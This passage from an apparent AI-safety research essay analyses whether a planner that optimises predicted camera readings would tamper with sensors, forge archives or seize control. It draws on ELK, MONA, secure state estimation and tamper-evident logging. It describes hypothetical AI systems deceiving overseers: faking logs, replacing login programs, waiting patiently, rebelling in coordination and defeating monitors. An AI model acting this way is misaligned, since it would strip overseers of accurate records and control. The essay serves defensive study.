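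Whether a learned planner would hide its takeover may depend on its goal. Christiano's *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* distinguishes a system that cares about the numbers entering its training data from one that has acquired an unrelated goal, such as its own survival, and performs well in training so that training won't change it. The first has a reason to falsify the archive, but the second has much less reason to do so once people can no longer interfere, so its takeover might well be visible in a forecast of the final record. The datacenter argument concerns systems that pursue good-looking data and adds little to the case for worrying about the others.

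The last step also requires the predictor to follow events from the break-in to the edited files, although its training data contain no takeovers. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a good predictor has to model the world beyond the camera's view, since any part of it could come to affect the camera. A more skilled predictor should therefore have some ability to foresee takeovers. But the state of an archive after humans lose control is very unlike anything in the data, and a well-calibrated predictor might be very uncertain about it. If it gave even a 10 per cent chance to footage that people would find strange or alarming, the takeover in the table would rank below guarding.

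### What if overseers read the data at once?

An overseer watching the live cameras at 10:00 on Tuesday would see the machines break in, regardless of what happens to the files on Friday. If the overseer can still stop them, the takeover fails, the archived readings stay correct, and an accurate predictor gives the plan a low score on Monday. If the overseer can only watch, live viewing hardly changes the score. Watching the cameras live therefore protects the owner to the extent that it makes takeovers less likely to succeed.

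An owner watching live can also compare the screen with the forecast and halt any plan at the first mismatch. The forecast for 10:00 shows an empty corridor, so machines on the screen at 10:00 would reveal that something is wrong. This check should defeat a slow takeover with visible early steps. But an accurate predictor would include the halt in its forecasts, so the planner would not choose a plan that the halt would defeat. The takeovers that still score well show nothing unusual until it is too late to intervene.

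Overseers also need data that has not passed through a machine the plan could control. Cold Takes' *Appendices* points out that ordinary operations on company servers generate and record Alex's reward. If Alex gained access to the computer that stores its logs and sends them to reviewers, it could edit the logs before anyone read them. It could also alter the rating page so that pressing "thumbs down" recorded a "thumbs up". Reading the records quickly would not help, because even the first record would be false.

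### Does it help to look only an hour ahead?

Even if the owner asks the predictor for only the next hour of readings, somebody could edit those files at any later time. Under the final-record interpretation, the forecast for 10:00 to 11:00 on Tuesday therefore still depends on who controls the archive years later.

Choosing actions an hour at a time doesn't solve this either. Suppose there is already a 10 per cent chance that a takeover will one day fill the archive with good footage, and that guarding the vault works 95 per cent of the time otherwise. This hour's file then has a

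0.10 + 0.90 × 0.95 = 95.5%

chance of looking good in the end. Now suppose that another set of commands guards the vault equally well but raises the chance of an eventual takeover to 15 per cent, perhaps by weakening a lock on the server room. Its score is

0.15 + 0.85 × 0.95 = 95.75%.

The planner ranks the second set higher. It only evaluates plans of an hour or less, yet each hour its choices slightly favour whatever brings a takeover closer.

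Setting a deadline for the record would work better. If a reading is defined as the file's contents at 11:00, a takeover can affect the reading only if it gains control of the file by then. But the predictor would have to learn that deadline, and the training data may leave it as ambiguous as the rest of the definition.

Short-sightedness has had some success where rewards are settled step by step. *MONA* (2025) describes a small simulated world, usually a four-by-four grid, in which an agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can block the camera with a box and then push every box into the hole. Blocking the camera earns nothing immediately, and the agent loses 0.01 points with each step, so only an agent optimising for later rewards has a reason to do it.

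*MONA* proposes optimising each step without regard to later rewards and using an overseer's approval to supply foresight. It reports that this can mitigate multi-step reward hacking. In the grid world, the researchers simulated the approval by calculating the best policy for the intended task, which nobody could do for a vault with thousands of actuators. The method also assumes that the reward for a step does not change afterwards. If a later takeover can rewrite the readings for that step, even a planner that optimises only the present step has an incentive to favour the takeover.

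### Can operators assume that they control their own data?

One reply is that operators can assume they control the data their AI system receives, because if they have lost that control, it is already too late. This assumption is reasonable for the data they have collected so far. People who train a predictor on their own servers usually decide what goes into the dataset, and they can use that power to shape what the predictor learns.

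The reply doesn't resolve the problem for a planner that compares predicted futures. The operators control the dataset on Monday, when they choose the plan. In one predicted future, they lose control on Tuesday, and the planner gives that future the highest score. The game would indeed be lost in that future, but the predicted readings show an empty corridor, so the loss of control doesn't lower its score.

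The owner might try asking what the readings would show if people kept control of the dataset. The takeover would then score badly, because it would have failed if people were still in control. But Hubinger and colleagues point out that people can condition a predictor only on observations. They can condition it on the camera showing a diamond, but not on the diamond being there, and for the same reason they can't condition it on people keeping control. The owner could add an observation that suggests people kept control, such as a message from the staff, dated next year, confirming that all is well, but whoever had seized the dataset could put that message there too.

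### Why the failure might be sudden

ARC warns that people who keep improving their measurements may end up with AI systems that perform well for a long time and then abruptly disempower them. One might instead expect worsening incidents that give people time to react. Christiano considers this in a world where AI systems write most code, run datacentres and monitor one another, and where people train them on measured results because they can't follow the details.

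Christiano ranks ways of corrupting those measurements from mild to extreme. A system might flatter the person who rates its work, write code that breaks the tests meant to check it, or produce elaborate false logs. It might replace the program that staff use to log in to a server, so that they can't find out what happened there. The most extreme step is a takeover, after which it no longer matters whether people want to correct the data. Most of the milder steps are mistakes for a system that optimizes for a high final score, since people eventually discover them and lower the score. Christiano therefore thinks it fairly likely that systems won't progress steadily from mild steps to extreme ones.

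A system penalised for tampering may learn to leave the measurements alone, or to leave them alone unless it can make sure that nobody ever flags the result. Both policies avoid every incident that people have caught and penalised, and Christiano doesn't know which one gradient descent would produce. Cold Takes predicts that penalties for warning signs would select for patience, because they discourage every detectable offence but can't be applied to a coup that stops anyone from imposing them.

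The vault example shows how a patient planner could look from outside. Suppose the chance of a successful takeover rises from 1 per cent to 99 per cent over ten years, as AI systems come to run more of the infrastructure, and that a successful takeover always includes faking the files. A final-record planner guards the vault until the chance passes 95 per cent, so the owner sees the same good results every year up to the switch.

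A penalty for failed takeovers would delay the planner's switch from guarding the vault to attempting a takeover. If good readings are worth 1 point, a theft 0 and a failed takeover −100, guarding is worth 0.95 points on average. A takeover with a 99 per cent chance of success is worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, so the planner keeps guarding. A takeover is the better choice only if its chance of success exceeds about 99.95 per cent. The delay may be long, perhaps permanent, but the owner would have no failed attempts to learn from during it.

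Christiano also gives a reason why many systems might fail together. As long as people and the other AI systems would defeat a lone rebel, each system does best to behave. Once enough others would join in, rebelling becomes the better choice for all of them at about the same time. A war that weakened human control could trigger this shift, and so could one system's strange behaviour if the others took it as a signal to rebel. This requires the systems to share the same fault, which is plausible if developers train them in similar ways.

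There are reasons to expect some warning. A system whose only goal was to control its own computer for thirty seconds would fail early and locally, which Christiano says could be a great source of evidence. Rough estimates would also produce failed attempts, because a planner that compares thousands of takeover plans will tend to pick one whose chances it has overestimated, much as the winner of an auction has often overvalued the prize. Christiano puts the probability of the outcomes in the talk at "tens of percent" and expects that, if the problem is real, laboratories will probably produce fairly compelling demonstrations of it beforehand.

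If people respond to the warnings only by penalising each incident, incidents should become rarer whether the systems have lost the tendency to corrupt the data or have learned when they would get caught. Cold Takes predicts that optimists and pessimists will interpret such a record in opposite ways, possibly for years. Nobody can safely test this by giving the systems a real opportunity to take over, and a staged opportunity is informative only if the systems can't tell that it is staged.

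## Can hardened sensors and protected records make tampering too difficult?

The aim of hardening sensors is to make doing the job more likely to produce good readings than tampering, so that the planner leaves the sensors alone. How hard the sensors must be depends on the job. If tampering would fool them half the time, they are hard enough when the best plan for guarding the vault has a 95 per cent chance of producing good readings, but not when it has a 40 per cent chance.

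ARC suggests installing many redundant sensors and having red teams, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, work out how someone could compromise the sensors. AI systems could help with both tasks. The contest would then be between AI systems that plan with an uninterpretable predictor and all other AI systems, rather than between people and a superhuman planner. ARC thinks it very plausible that people and AI assistants together could win this contest, especially if they give the planning systems few opportunities to reach the sensors, but says this depends on substantial empirical assumptions.

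The sensors only have to provide enough evidence to settle a debate about whether tampering might explain a particular set of actions and observations, even if they don't directly show that a rebellion is under way. People can judge this very conservatively and reject a plan if it involves anything odd that the AI could have avoided. If a plan for fighting off a thief covers a lens for two seconds, the owner can refuse it and ask for one that doesn't. The proposal is based on ARC's view that a human rebellion today could hardly succeed without leaving a trace.

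An owner who rejected every oddity would reject a lot of honest work. If each of 20 sensors has an innocent fault on 1 per cent of days, at least one will have a fault on 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18 per cent, of days. The owner would probably be tempted to relax the rule.

### Tampering that requires trying

Making sensors that a powerful AI can't fool seems hard. ARC also has a less demanding plan, to make sensors that nobody fools by accident, which seems much easier. A planner that sent random commands to the vault might jam a door, but it would almost never produce a convincing film of a diamond. A system that proposes only coherent plans would tamper successfully somewhat more often, because the skills needed to run a building would also help it interfere with the cameras. ARC hopes that these skills still won't be enough unless the system is specifically trying to tamper.

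If so, the owner can examine the system that proposes the plans. Even if the predictor can't tell a real diamond from a staged one, the proposing system may need to tell them apart to aim at staging one. ARC considers both parts of this plan challenging and expects the second to be the main obstacle. If a predictor can forecast success without distinguishing how it comes about, a proposing system might find successful plans without making that distinction either.

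Delegation is a further difficulty, because building an agent to do the tampering is a simple plan that works against any sensor. A system might propose this plan without aiming at the sensors itself, so hardening can't reduce the chance of accidental tampering to zero. ARC replies that the new agent would still have to tamper deliberately, so there would still be deliberate tampering to detect. People could also watch for signs of delegation, and friendly AI systems could build their own agents to defend the sensors.

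Delegation also weakens a useful warning sign. A former ARC researcher explains in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* that half-finished tampering tends to make sensors disagree, with one camera showing a diamond and the other showing none. If the AI hires people to tamper and only half of its plan is carried out, the result is more likely to be plainly good or plainly bad, because the people either do the whole job or never start. Supervising delegation seems feasible for an AI that guards a vault and rarely hires anyone, but it would be much harder for one that runs a company and assigns work all day.

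### Twenty sensors and one archive

Suppose the vault has 20 sensors, and a tampering plan has a one-half chance of fooling each of them independently. The chance that it fools all 20 is

(1/2)^20 = 1/1,048,576,

or about one in a million. A strict owner can use this figure because a single camera showing an empty pedestal is enough to reject the plan.

The protection also depends on where the uncertainty comes from. If chance events during the theft determine which sensors fail, the predictor gives every tampering plan about a one-in-a-million chance of success, and a longer search doesn't help. But if the outcome depends on details of the plan whose effects the predictor can work out beforehand, a planner that examines a million varied plans has about a 61 per cent chance of finding one that fools every sensor. The unsuccessful plans raise no alarm because the planner never carries them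 out.

Nor are real sensors fully independent. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a plan gains control of the network that carries all 20 signals. The chance of faking every reading is then

0.01 + 0.99 × (1/2)^20 ≈ 0.010001,

about ten thousand times higher than before. Another 20 sensors on the same network would leave it at about 1 per cent.

How much the sensors share depends on what the predictor treats as a reading:

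| Interpretation | Ways to make all 20 readings look good | When the interference must happen |
|---|---|---|
| Camera output | Deceive 20 devices | By the time the devices record |
| First record | Deceive 20 devices, or control the network or server | By the time the server writes the files |
| Final record | Any of the above, or control the archive | At any time, including years later |

Under the final-record interpretation, a forger who controls the archive doesn't have to succeed at 20 separate deceptions, so the one-in-a-million figure doesn't apply. The forger does need 20 films that agree with one another, which is more work than making one. A takeover that scored 99 per cent with one camera would score nearly as well with 2,000, unless the extra cameras helped people stop it in time.

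Extra sensors can therefore make small frauds rarer while leaving the archive as exposed as it was at the start.

### What readings alone can establish

Control engineers study a more precise version of this problem. The operators of a power grid or water network use many sensors to work out its true state, but someone may have corrupted some of them.

Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, analyse systems that follow linear equations. They show that interference is undetectable if some normal operating condition would have given the same readings. If y(x, u, t) is the reading at time t, given a starting state x and interference u, the condition is

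y(x₁, u, t) = y(x₂, 0, t)

at every time t, for some pair of starting states x₁ and x₂. A better consistency check wouldn't help, because the readings contain no inconsistency. False readings are harder to match to a normal condition when the monitor follows them over time, since they then have to change as the real system would. The vault gets little benefit from this, because a diamond sitting on a pedestal barely changes.

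The operators can sometimes recover the true state despite the corruption. In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) consider a system in which up to q sensors may report anything. The operators don't know which sensors are corrupt, but the set stays the same over time. They prove that recovery is always possible if and only if every two different starting states would give different readings on more than 2q sensors when nobody interferes. If two states differed on only 2q sensors, an attacker could falsify half of them and produce data that fit both states equally well.

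Two states can differ on at most p sensors, so q must be less than half of p. For almost all linear systems, q can be as high as ⌈p/2 − 1⌉, the largest whole number below half of p. That allows two corrupt sensors out of five, or nine out of twenty.

Five thermometers in a cold store illustrate the limit. Suppose the cooling has failed and the temperature is 15 °C. The accurate thermometers read exactly 15 and the false ones read 4. The engineers assume that at most two are false.

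| False thermometers | Readings in °C | What the engineers conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 4, 4, 15, 15, 15 | 15, correctly |
| Three | 4, 4, 4, 15, 15 | 4, wrongly |
| Five | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4, with no sign of a problem |

With three false thermometers, the engineers get the temperature wrong but can still see that the readings disagree. Finding the temperature by majority takes three accurate thermometers, but one is enough to reveal a disagreement. ARC's conservative standard only requires detecting the disagreement, so it can tolerate many more corrupt sensors than a method that has to recover the true value.

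The limit of two out of five assumes that every thermometer reads differently at the two temperatures. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) gives a five-sensor example in which one sensor reads the same in both possible states. The equivalent here would be a thermometer whose scale stops at 3 °C. If it reads "above 3" and the others read 4, 4, 15 and 15, either temperature could be the true one, with two thermometers reading falsely. For the same reason, a smoke detector adds a sensor to the vault but no evidence about the diamond.

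The number of corrupt sensors a method can tolerate depends on its assumptions. According to *Secure Set-based State Estimation for Safety-Critical Applications under Adversarial Attacks on Sensors* (2023), the fundamental assumption of methods that produce a single estimate is that fewer than half of the sensors are corrupt. The paper's own method needs only one uncorrupted sensor at any time, but it produces a set of possible states that is certain to include the true one. For the thermometers, such a set might contain both 4 and 15. *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) reports that, under further conditions, two methods can recover the exact state even when more than half of the sensors are corrupt.

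All of these results take the list of sensors as given. Fawzi and colleagues allow corruption on the link between a sensor and the receiver, but their model doesn't include attacks on the receiver itself. Someone who rewrites the archive can falsify every reading at once, which the standard theorem doesn't cover. The theorem also can't determine whether a predictor treats a reading as the number that arrived or the number on the disk years later.

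Recent causal research has a similar gap. In *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies*, Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken (2026) distinguish errors in a recorded value from changes in the process that produced it. Only a change in the process can affect variables further along. Suppose a gauge shows a surge in pressure, which normally increases the flow through a pipe. If the flow has surged too, the pressure probably did rise, but if the flow is normal, the gauge is probably wrong.

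The method requires a diagram of which variables affect which, which the user can supply or the method can learn from data, with exactly one recorded value for each variable. It doesn't determine which step in the recording chain should supply that value. Suhr and colleagues show that when a variable affects nothing else in the diagram, the two kinds of anomaly can be impossible to tell apart. The diamond is close to this case, because little in the vault except the sensors depends on it. Their method also favours explanations with few separate failures, which is reasonable for accidents but not for a planner that coordinates 20 false readings.

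### What protected records guarantee

An owner worried about the archive could try to make its files impossible to rewrite unnoticed. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, by Schneier and Kelsey, describes a log for a computer that an attacker might later capture. The computer authenticates each entry with a secret key, uses a one-way hash function to turn that key into the key for the next entry, and then erases the old key. A one-way hash function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse.

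Suppose machines break into the server room at 10:00 and capture the logging computer at 10:05. They find the key for the next entry but can't use it to work out the key for 10:00. If they alter or delete the record of their arrival, a trusted computer elsewhere can detect this when it checks the log. Preventing deletion takes something physical, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. No method protects entries made after 10:05, because the machines then control what the computer writes.

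The trusted computer is a weak point because it stores the first key and can calculate all the later ones. Machines that captured both it and the logging computer could forge the whole log. Schneier and Kelsey note that a constant, reliable connection would let the logging computer send every entry to the trusted one immediately. That would protect the film of the break-in from a thief who reached only the server room, but not from machines that controlled both computers.

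Public logs let many people check whether records have been altered. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies logs for certificates, the digital documents used to verify the identity of websites. The log hashes each entry, then combines the hashes in pairs until a single hash remains. That hash is a cryptographic commitment, so once it is public, nobody can change an entry without producing a mismatch. The log can later prove that its current contents include everything covered by an earlier hash. For a million entries, the proof needs at most 21 hashes. Laurie and colleagues note that the same mechanism could log any binary data, which would include camera footage.

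Such a log can't prevent anyone from issuing a bad certificate, but it lets others discover one. A dishonest log operator could also show different people different versions of the log, and Laurie and colleagues conclude that users still have to treat each log as a trusted third party. Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* assumes that nobody trusts the logger, and relies on auditors to make it prove that past entries are still present and that its history hasn't changed. If a takeover leaves no auditors, nobody will demand that proof.

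Sending copies to outsiders preserves the footage itself, which a hash can't do. The safeguards offer different protection:

| Safeguard | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Published hash of a file | Anyone with the hash can check whether a file is the original | Someone destroys the original |
| Append-only log | Auditors can detect changed or missing entries | The log shows auditors different versions, and they never compare them |
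| Copies held by outsiders | The footage survives while one outsider keeps a true copy | Someone captures every copy |

None of these safeguards ensures that the original entry is true. If a thief tapes a picture of the diamond over the lens, the misleading footage can still have a valid hash, an unbroken history and 50 exact copies.

### When the forecast leaves out the protected record

Suppose the owner publishes a hash of each day's footage and gives copies to ten outsiders. If machines took over and replaced the footage on the company's server, the published hash would show that the new footage was forged. But a final-record predictor that counts only the server's file would still predict the forged footage, so the evidence of forgery wouldn't affect the plan's score.

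Adding the result of the hash check to the data that the predictor forecasts would not be enough, because the result would be another entry in the dataset, and machines that replaced the film could also write "check passed". The owner would do better to define the reading as the version that matches the published hash, or as the copy that the outsiders hold. Such a definition is easy to write down, but clean training data don't show whether the predictor uses it.

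If the predictor does adopt it, the protection can change the planner's choice. Suppose a takeover has a 99 per cent chance of success, and the machines then have a 50 per cent chance of finding and replacing every protected copy. If the protected copies count as the reading, the takeover scores about 50 per cent, well below the 95 per cent for guarding the vault. If the server's file counts instead, the takeover still scores about 99 per cent, even though the outsiders have done the same work to protect the copies.

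An append-only log adds much less protection with a first-record predictor. It would still help people keep the training data accurate and later investigate what happened.

### Would the balance of power hold?

ARC has another objection to relying on hardened sensors, which would apply even if everyone agreed on what a reading was. The most capable AI systems would still, in a strong sense, "want" to tamper, and only the defenders' greater physical power would stop them. ARC describes such a world as "highly unstable and vulnerable to mistaken assumptions or external shocks". For example, a war might cut off the outside custodians, or a flaw might turn up in a chip that every camera uses. The planner would then choose to tamper, even though its training and aims had not changed.

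ARC concedes that careful study of the actual risks might remove this unease. The best reply is probably that stability depends on how far honest work outscores tampering. If guarding the vault scores 95 per cent and tampering scores one in a million, the planner would still guard the vault even if the estimate for tampering were 100,000 times too low. Better AI could also strengthen the defence by finding weaknesses before a planner exploits them.

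Hardening might also be needed only until researchers find something better. ARC thinks that even in relatively pessimistic worlds these problems may be surmountable for a long time, possibly through the arrival of fairly superhuman systems. The longer that period lasts, the greater the risk that hardening fails. If there were a 1 per cent chance each year of a shock that made tampering succeed, the chance of at least one shock would be about 5 per cent over five years and about 39 per cent over fifty.

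This is a good case for using hardened sensors on jobs that AI systems can do reliably, if the sensors share few weak points and people can keep improving them. The case is weaker for very difficult jobs, and weakest for a final-record predictor with an unprotected archive, where the defenders may have no margin.

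## Can training settle what the predictor treats as a sensor?

Later edits to an archive may be dangerous mainly because the predictor counts them as part of the reading. If so, the owner could try to train a predictor that ignores them. Training it requires examples on which the intended interpretation and its rivals give different forecasts. Clean footage contains no such examples, so the owner has to add something to the data or to the questions. Christiano has discussed several ways of doing this and constructed a counterexample to each.

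### Sensors kept out of training

The owner could hide extra sensors in the vault, such as a scale under the pedestal. Nobody trains the predictor to forecast their readings, but the people who label training examples see them before they say where the diamond is. If a picture covers the lens and the scale shows an empty pedestal, the labellers answer "gone". A human simulator that considers only the camera footage then gives the wrong answer, and training corrects it.

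Christiano worries that training would produce a better human simulator that also forecasts the hidden sensors' readings and predicts what a person who saw everything would conclude. This needn't take much more computation. The model might detect the devices in the room or infer them from the owner's past behaviour, and when in doubt it can forecast a sensor's reading and assume that somebody saw it. Such a reporter passes training but fails on any plan that also fools the scale.

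One reply is to install the hidden sensors only after collecting all the training data, and to keep the owner's past actions out of the data. A more elaborate reply is to train a reporter that takes the hidden readings as an input and relies on them over any other evidence. When the planner compares plans, the owner gives this reporter a fixed recording of an uneventful night instead of the hidden readings. Fooling the hidden scale then does not raise a plan's score, so the search does not select for plans that do it.

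This scheme should help against narrow tricks, because the scale would expose a plan that only covered the camera. But it doesn't penalize a plan that also fools the scale. A takeover that captures every file in the building fools the hidden sensors as a side effect, so the scheme doesn't rank it below honest guarding.

### Sensors that nobody built

The owner could install randomly chosen sensors in random places and train the predictor to give each sensor's reading from its description. Later the owner could have it predict the readings of imaginary sensors, such as a camera inside the pedestal. Machines can't tamper with these sensors because they don't exist.

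In training, though, every description belongs to a device that someone installed. Two rules fit those examples equally well. The first predicts what a device of that description would record. The second predicts what the dataset will contain, given that somebody typed the description into it. For the imaginary camera, the second rule might produce an error message, or whatever a person who enters false descriptions would put beside them. Christiano thinks the second rule may well be more natural for a predictor that understands the world, because the first requires reasoning about a situation that the predictor has strong evidence against, and no training example required such reasoning.

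Language models have a similar problem. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a model given text about a very unlikely event may treat the text as a prompt and predict how a person would extend it. They are unsure how a model would generalise, but think it is at least plausible that it would do so as intended. They also expect developers to solve the problem for commercial reasons, since a model that only extends prompts is useless. The same pressure would help the vault's owner if the predictor returned static for every imaginary sensor, because the failure would be obvious.

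Even a predictor that follows the intended rule may give an unhelpful answer. Suppose a plan sends machines to find and alter every sensor in the vault. If there had been a camera inside the pedestal, the machines would have altered it too, so the correct prediction of what it would have shown is the altered picture.

A critic of this objection suggests asking about light instead of a camera. The predictor would have to predict the image produced if the light passing through a pinhole at certain coordinates fell on a plane behind it and someone digitised the pattern in the usual format. This question is better because it leaves out both the device and the recording chain. But the owner still has to train the predictor to answer it, using targets from real cameras or somebody's calculations. Christiano replies that the predictor could instead learn to forecast the output of whatever process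 produced those targets.

The owner could also wait until the plan has finished and then build a real sensor, perhaps with another AI designing the experiment. The machines might control that sensor too, and an AI asked to expose a fraud could stage one where there was none. The owner might therefore distrust a room only if a short experiment exposes something, in the hope that revealing a fraud takes fewer steps than staging one. Christiano's counterexample is a fraud that takes longer to expose the more work went into it. Suppose exposing a fraud takes *N* steps when creating it took 10*N* + 100. A simple fraud that took 200 steps to create then takes 10 to expose, and an elaborate one that took 3,100 takes 300. An experiment of 300 steps is long enough to stage a simple fraud, so the owner couldn't rely on it and would trust the room with the elaborate fraud.

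### Training data with a tampering alarm

The owner could try to teach the predictor that tampering always sets off an alarm. One proposal does this with a microphone:

1. The microphone records in a corner of the vault while a camera films the room.
2. A robot arm damages the microphone so that it no longer picks up footsteps.
3. Staff replace it with an identical one, and somebody walks underneath.
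4. Staff splice the audio together. It contains the first microphone's recording, then an alarm signal for as long as the arm was tampering, then the footsteps from the second microphone.
5. They cut the replacement out of the video and train the predictor to forecast the spliced audio from the video and the arm's movements.

Training penalises a predictor that treats the damage as affecting the reading, because it forecasts silence. A predictor that forecasts an alarm followed by normal sound makes no errors. If this second predictor applied the same rule to a takeover, its forecast would include the alarm, and the owner would reject the plan.

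Christiano's reply applies here too. The predictor may learn to forecast whatever the staff splice together, and that rule fits every constructed example as well as the intended rule does. The two rules make different predictions after a takeover, when there are no staff to add the alarm. The method could also backfire, because each spliced clip differs from what any microphone produced, which is evidence for the final record and against the camera-output interpretation.

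The owner could try to hide the splicing, for instance by training a classifier to recognise spliced clips and improving the clips until the classifier misses them. But the predictor may still detect splices that the classifier doesn't. Hubinger and colleagues note that some features of the world are easier to check than to fake, such as the factors of a very large number, and that a model shown a video with subtle violations of physics might treat it as an animated film. Christiano doubts that developers can remove whole kinds of knowledge from a capable model without harming its performance, since it would be hard to know much about human civilisation without knowing that people can build microphones.

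Varying how the alarm clips are made would probably help. If five unrelated teams each used a different method, a rule describing all five procedures would be more complicated than "alarm during tampering". But a predictor that forecasts what the dataset contains would still fit the training data, because all five teams' clips end up in the dataset.

### Dates, sources and deadlines

Labels might let the owner specify the intended interpretation in the question. For language models, Hubinger and colleagues suggest placing the date and web address at random points in the training text, so that developers can insert an empty label after any passage and check what date and source the model predicts. These predictions would be some evidence of where the model treats the passage as coming from.

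In the vault, the most useful label would probably be when someone read the file. Suppose the owner keeps dated snapshots of the archive, so the same clip can appear as read on Monday and again as read on Friday, after somebody overwrote it. A predictor trained on such pairs has to use the reading time. The owner could then ask for the clip from Tuesday at 10:00 as read at 10:01, and a forecast that followed the label as intended would leave out anything that happened to the file on Friday.

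However, machines that controlled the archive on Friday could attach the label "read on Tuesday at 10:01" to a forged clip. If every label in training is true, the examples don't distinguish clips that someone read at 10:01 from clips that merely have that label.

Hubinger and colleagues recommend that developers commit to using only genuine labels in training, and make this commitment as obvious to the model as possible. They think developers could still use false labels in their questions, provided the model had learned to predict only its training data. If it had learned to predict any data stream that resembled its training data, false labels in questions could also mislead it. The current developers' commitment doesn't bind whoever controls the archive after a takeover.

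A strict time limit would exclude late edits altogether. The owner needs this limit to be a rolling deadline, under which each day's reading is whatever the file contains at midnight that day. If the predictor instead treats its data as ending on a fixed date, the owner can't use it to plan for any day after that date.

To teach this, the owner would train on midnight snapshots and ignore later changes. But the snapshots are files too, and somebody could rewrite them. Ordinary development can also make a deadline unclear. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model trained on data from 2021 and then further on data from 2022. If the model had treated 2021 as the end of its data, it would have been wrong.

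### Experiments that pull the interpretations apart

The owner can have staff interfere with the recording chain on purpose instead of waiting for faults. The table covers the case where the camera films a normal vault and the predictor can foresee what the staff will do.

| What the staff do | What training compares the forecast with | Interpretations that still fit |
|---|---|---|
| Black out the clip on its way to the server | Black | First record, final record |
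| Black it out, then restore the camera's own copy | Vault | Camera output, final record |
| Overwrite the stored clip with a test pattern | Test pattern | Final record |
| Overwrite the stored clip, then restore the original | Vault | All three |

No experiment can refute the final-record interpretation, because training compares forecasts only with what the dataset contains. Unfortunately, it is also the interpretation that makes takeovers attractive.

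The owner can still make the camera-output interpretation easier to learn. If staff interfere with the file in hundreds of different ways and always restore the camera's copy, a predictor that ignores interference is always right and doesn't have to track edits and repairs. A network with limited capacity may well learn to predict this way. Its predictions would differ from a final-record predictor's only when nobody repaired the file, as after a takeover.

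Cohen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about agents that learn from reward. On a distal model, reward depends on the thing the designers care about, such as a safe diamond. On a proximal model, it depends on the last steps of the process that delivers the reward, such as the number that reaches the agent. The two models make the same predictions when the process works properly. An agent can test them by creating a situation where their predictions differ, for example by covering the lens with a picture of the diamond when the pedestal is empty. Suppose the distal model assigns a probability of 0.001 to a high reward in that situation, and the proximal model assigns 0.99. If a high reward arrives, the test favours the proximal model by 990 to 1. Two independent tests with that result favour it by almost a million to one.

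No observation can refute the proximal model. If the designers notice the picture and send a low reward, that is also consistent with the proximal model, because the designers changed the number.

Whether an agent would run the test depends on how far ahead it plans. Suppose guarding the vault earns 0.95 points a day and the agent gives the proximal model a 10 per cent chance. Tampering earns 1 point a day if that model is right and nothing if it is wrong. The expected loss from tampering for a day as a test is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 points. The expected gain is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 points for that day and each later day, so the test is worthwhile if the agent expects to run for more than 171 days. A short-sighted agent wouldn't run it, and a strongly risk-averse one might not. Cohen and colleagues discuss short-sightedness and risk aversion as possible remedies but have concerns about each.

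The basic agent in *MONA*'s grid world never has to discover what its reward depends on, because *MONA* creates it with value iteration, which calculates the best policy from a complete description of the world.

The argument needs an agent that thinks of both models, doesn't start with a strong bias towards the distal one, and can test them easily. *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a Hear This Idea interview, discusses two deeper objections. The first is that a trained system may not aim at reward. Reward adjusts the network during training, but the network could end up pursuing something else, and then it would have no reason to investigate where reward comes from. The second is an analogy with evolution, which selected people for having descendants without making descendants their main aim in life. The interview discusses whether that analogy is strong enough to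 remove the worry.

These objections matter less for the vault's predictor, because a forecast of the final record can mislead the owner whether or not the predictor aims at anything. The predictor also can't run tests, so it has to learn from whatever faults and edits its data contain. But if the owner keeps retraining it on the results of the planner's choices, the planner's tampering will serve as tests.

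### Separating "someone stated X" from "X is true"

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, proposes changing how training data describe their own origin. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, he launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025. LawZero is building a system called Scientist AI. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* describes the system's two main parts, one that estimates probabilities and another that generates hypotheses about the world.

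Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* presents the central idea. A sentence X from a web page or a scientific paper enters the training data as "someone wrote X", which is true even if X is false. Developers use the form "X is true" only for statements they are sure of, such as proven theorems. A user can then ask what a person would say about X or whether X is true, and should get different answers when people are mistaken. This is meant to address the difference between a human simulator and a direct translator.

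Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They classify every record as either a communication act or a factual observation. A communication act states that a named source said something at a certain time and place, for example that the Flat Earth Society claimed in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. A factual observation is a measured value, the output of a computation, or a proven statement. They train the predictor to approximate the Bayesian posterior, the probability of each statement given a prior and a fixed set of records.

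Few records state facts directly, so the predictor needs another way to learn to judge them. A component called the Explainer suggests hidden causes for each record. When a record says someone claimed X, the suggestions must include "X is true", and the predictor must assign that a probability. Bengio and colleagues expect training to favour true facts because they explain many records at once, across different authors, languages and measurements.

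The same separation can be made for a camera file, but not with the categories as they stand. Bengio and colleagues place a "directly measured value" among the facts and assume that every observation in the dataset is true. A stored clip of the diamond could support at least four factual statements:

- The disk held a clip showing the diamond when training read it.
- The server first wrote a clip showing the diamond.
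- The camera produced an image of the diamond at 10:00.
- The diamond was on its pedestal at 10:00.

The people who assemble the dataset can be sure only of the first. A natural extension would treat the server as a speaker. The dataset would record that on a certain date the server supplied a clip labelled "Tuesday, 10:00" that showed the diamond. The other three statements would be possible explanations, each with its own probability. For the takeover plan, the predictor could then give the final file a 99 per cent chance of looking good and the camera's own output a 2 per cent chance. The owner could also ask about the diamond directly.

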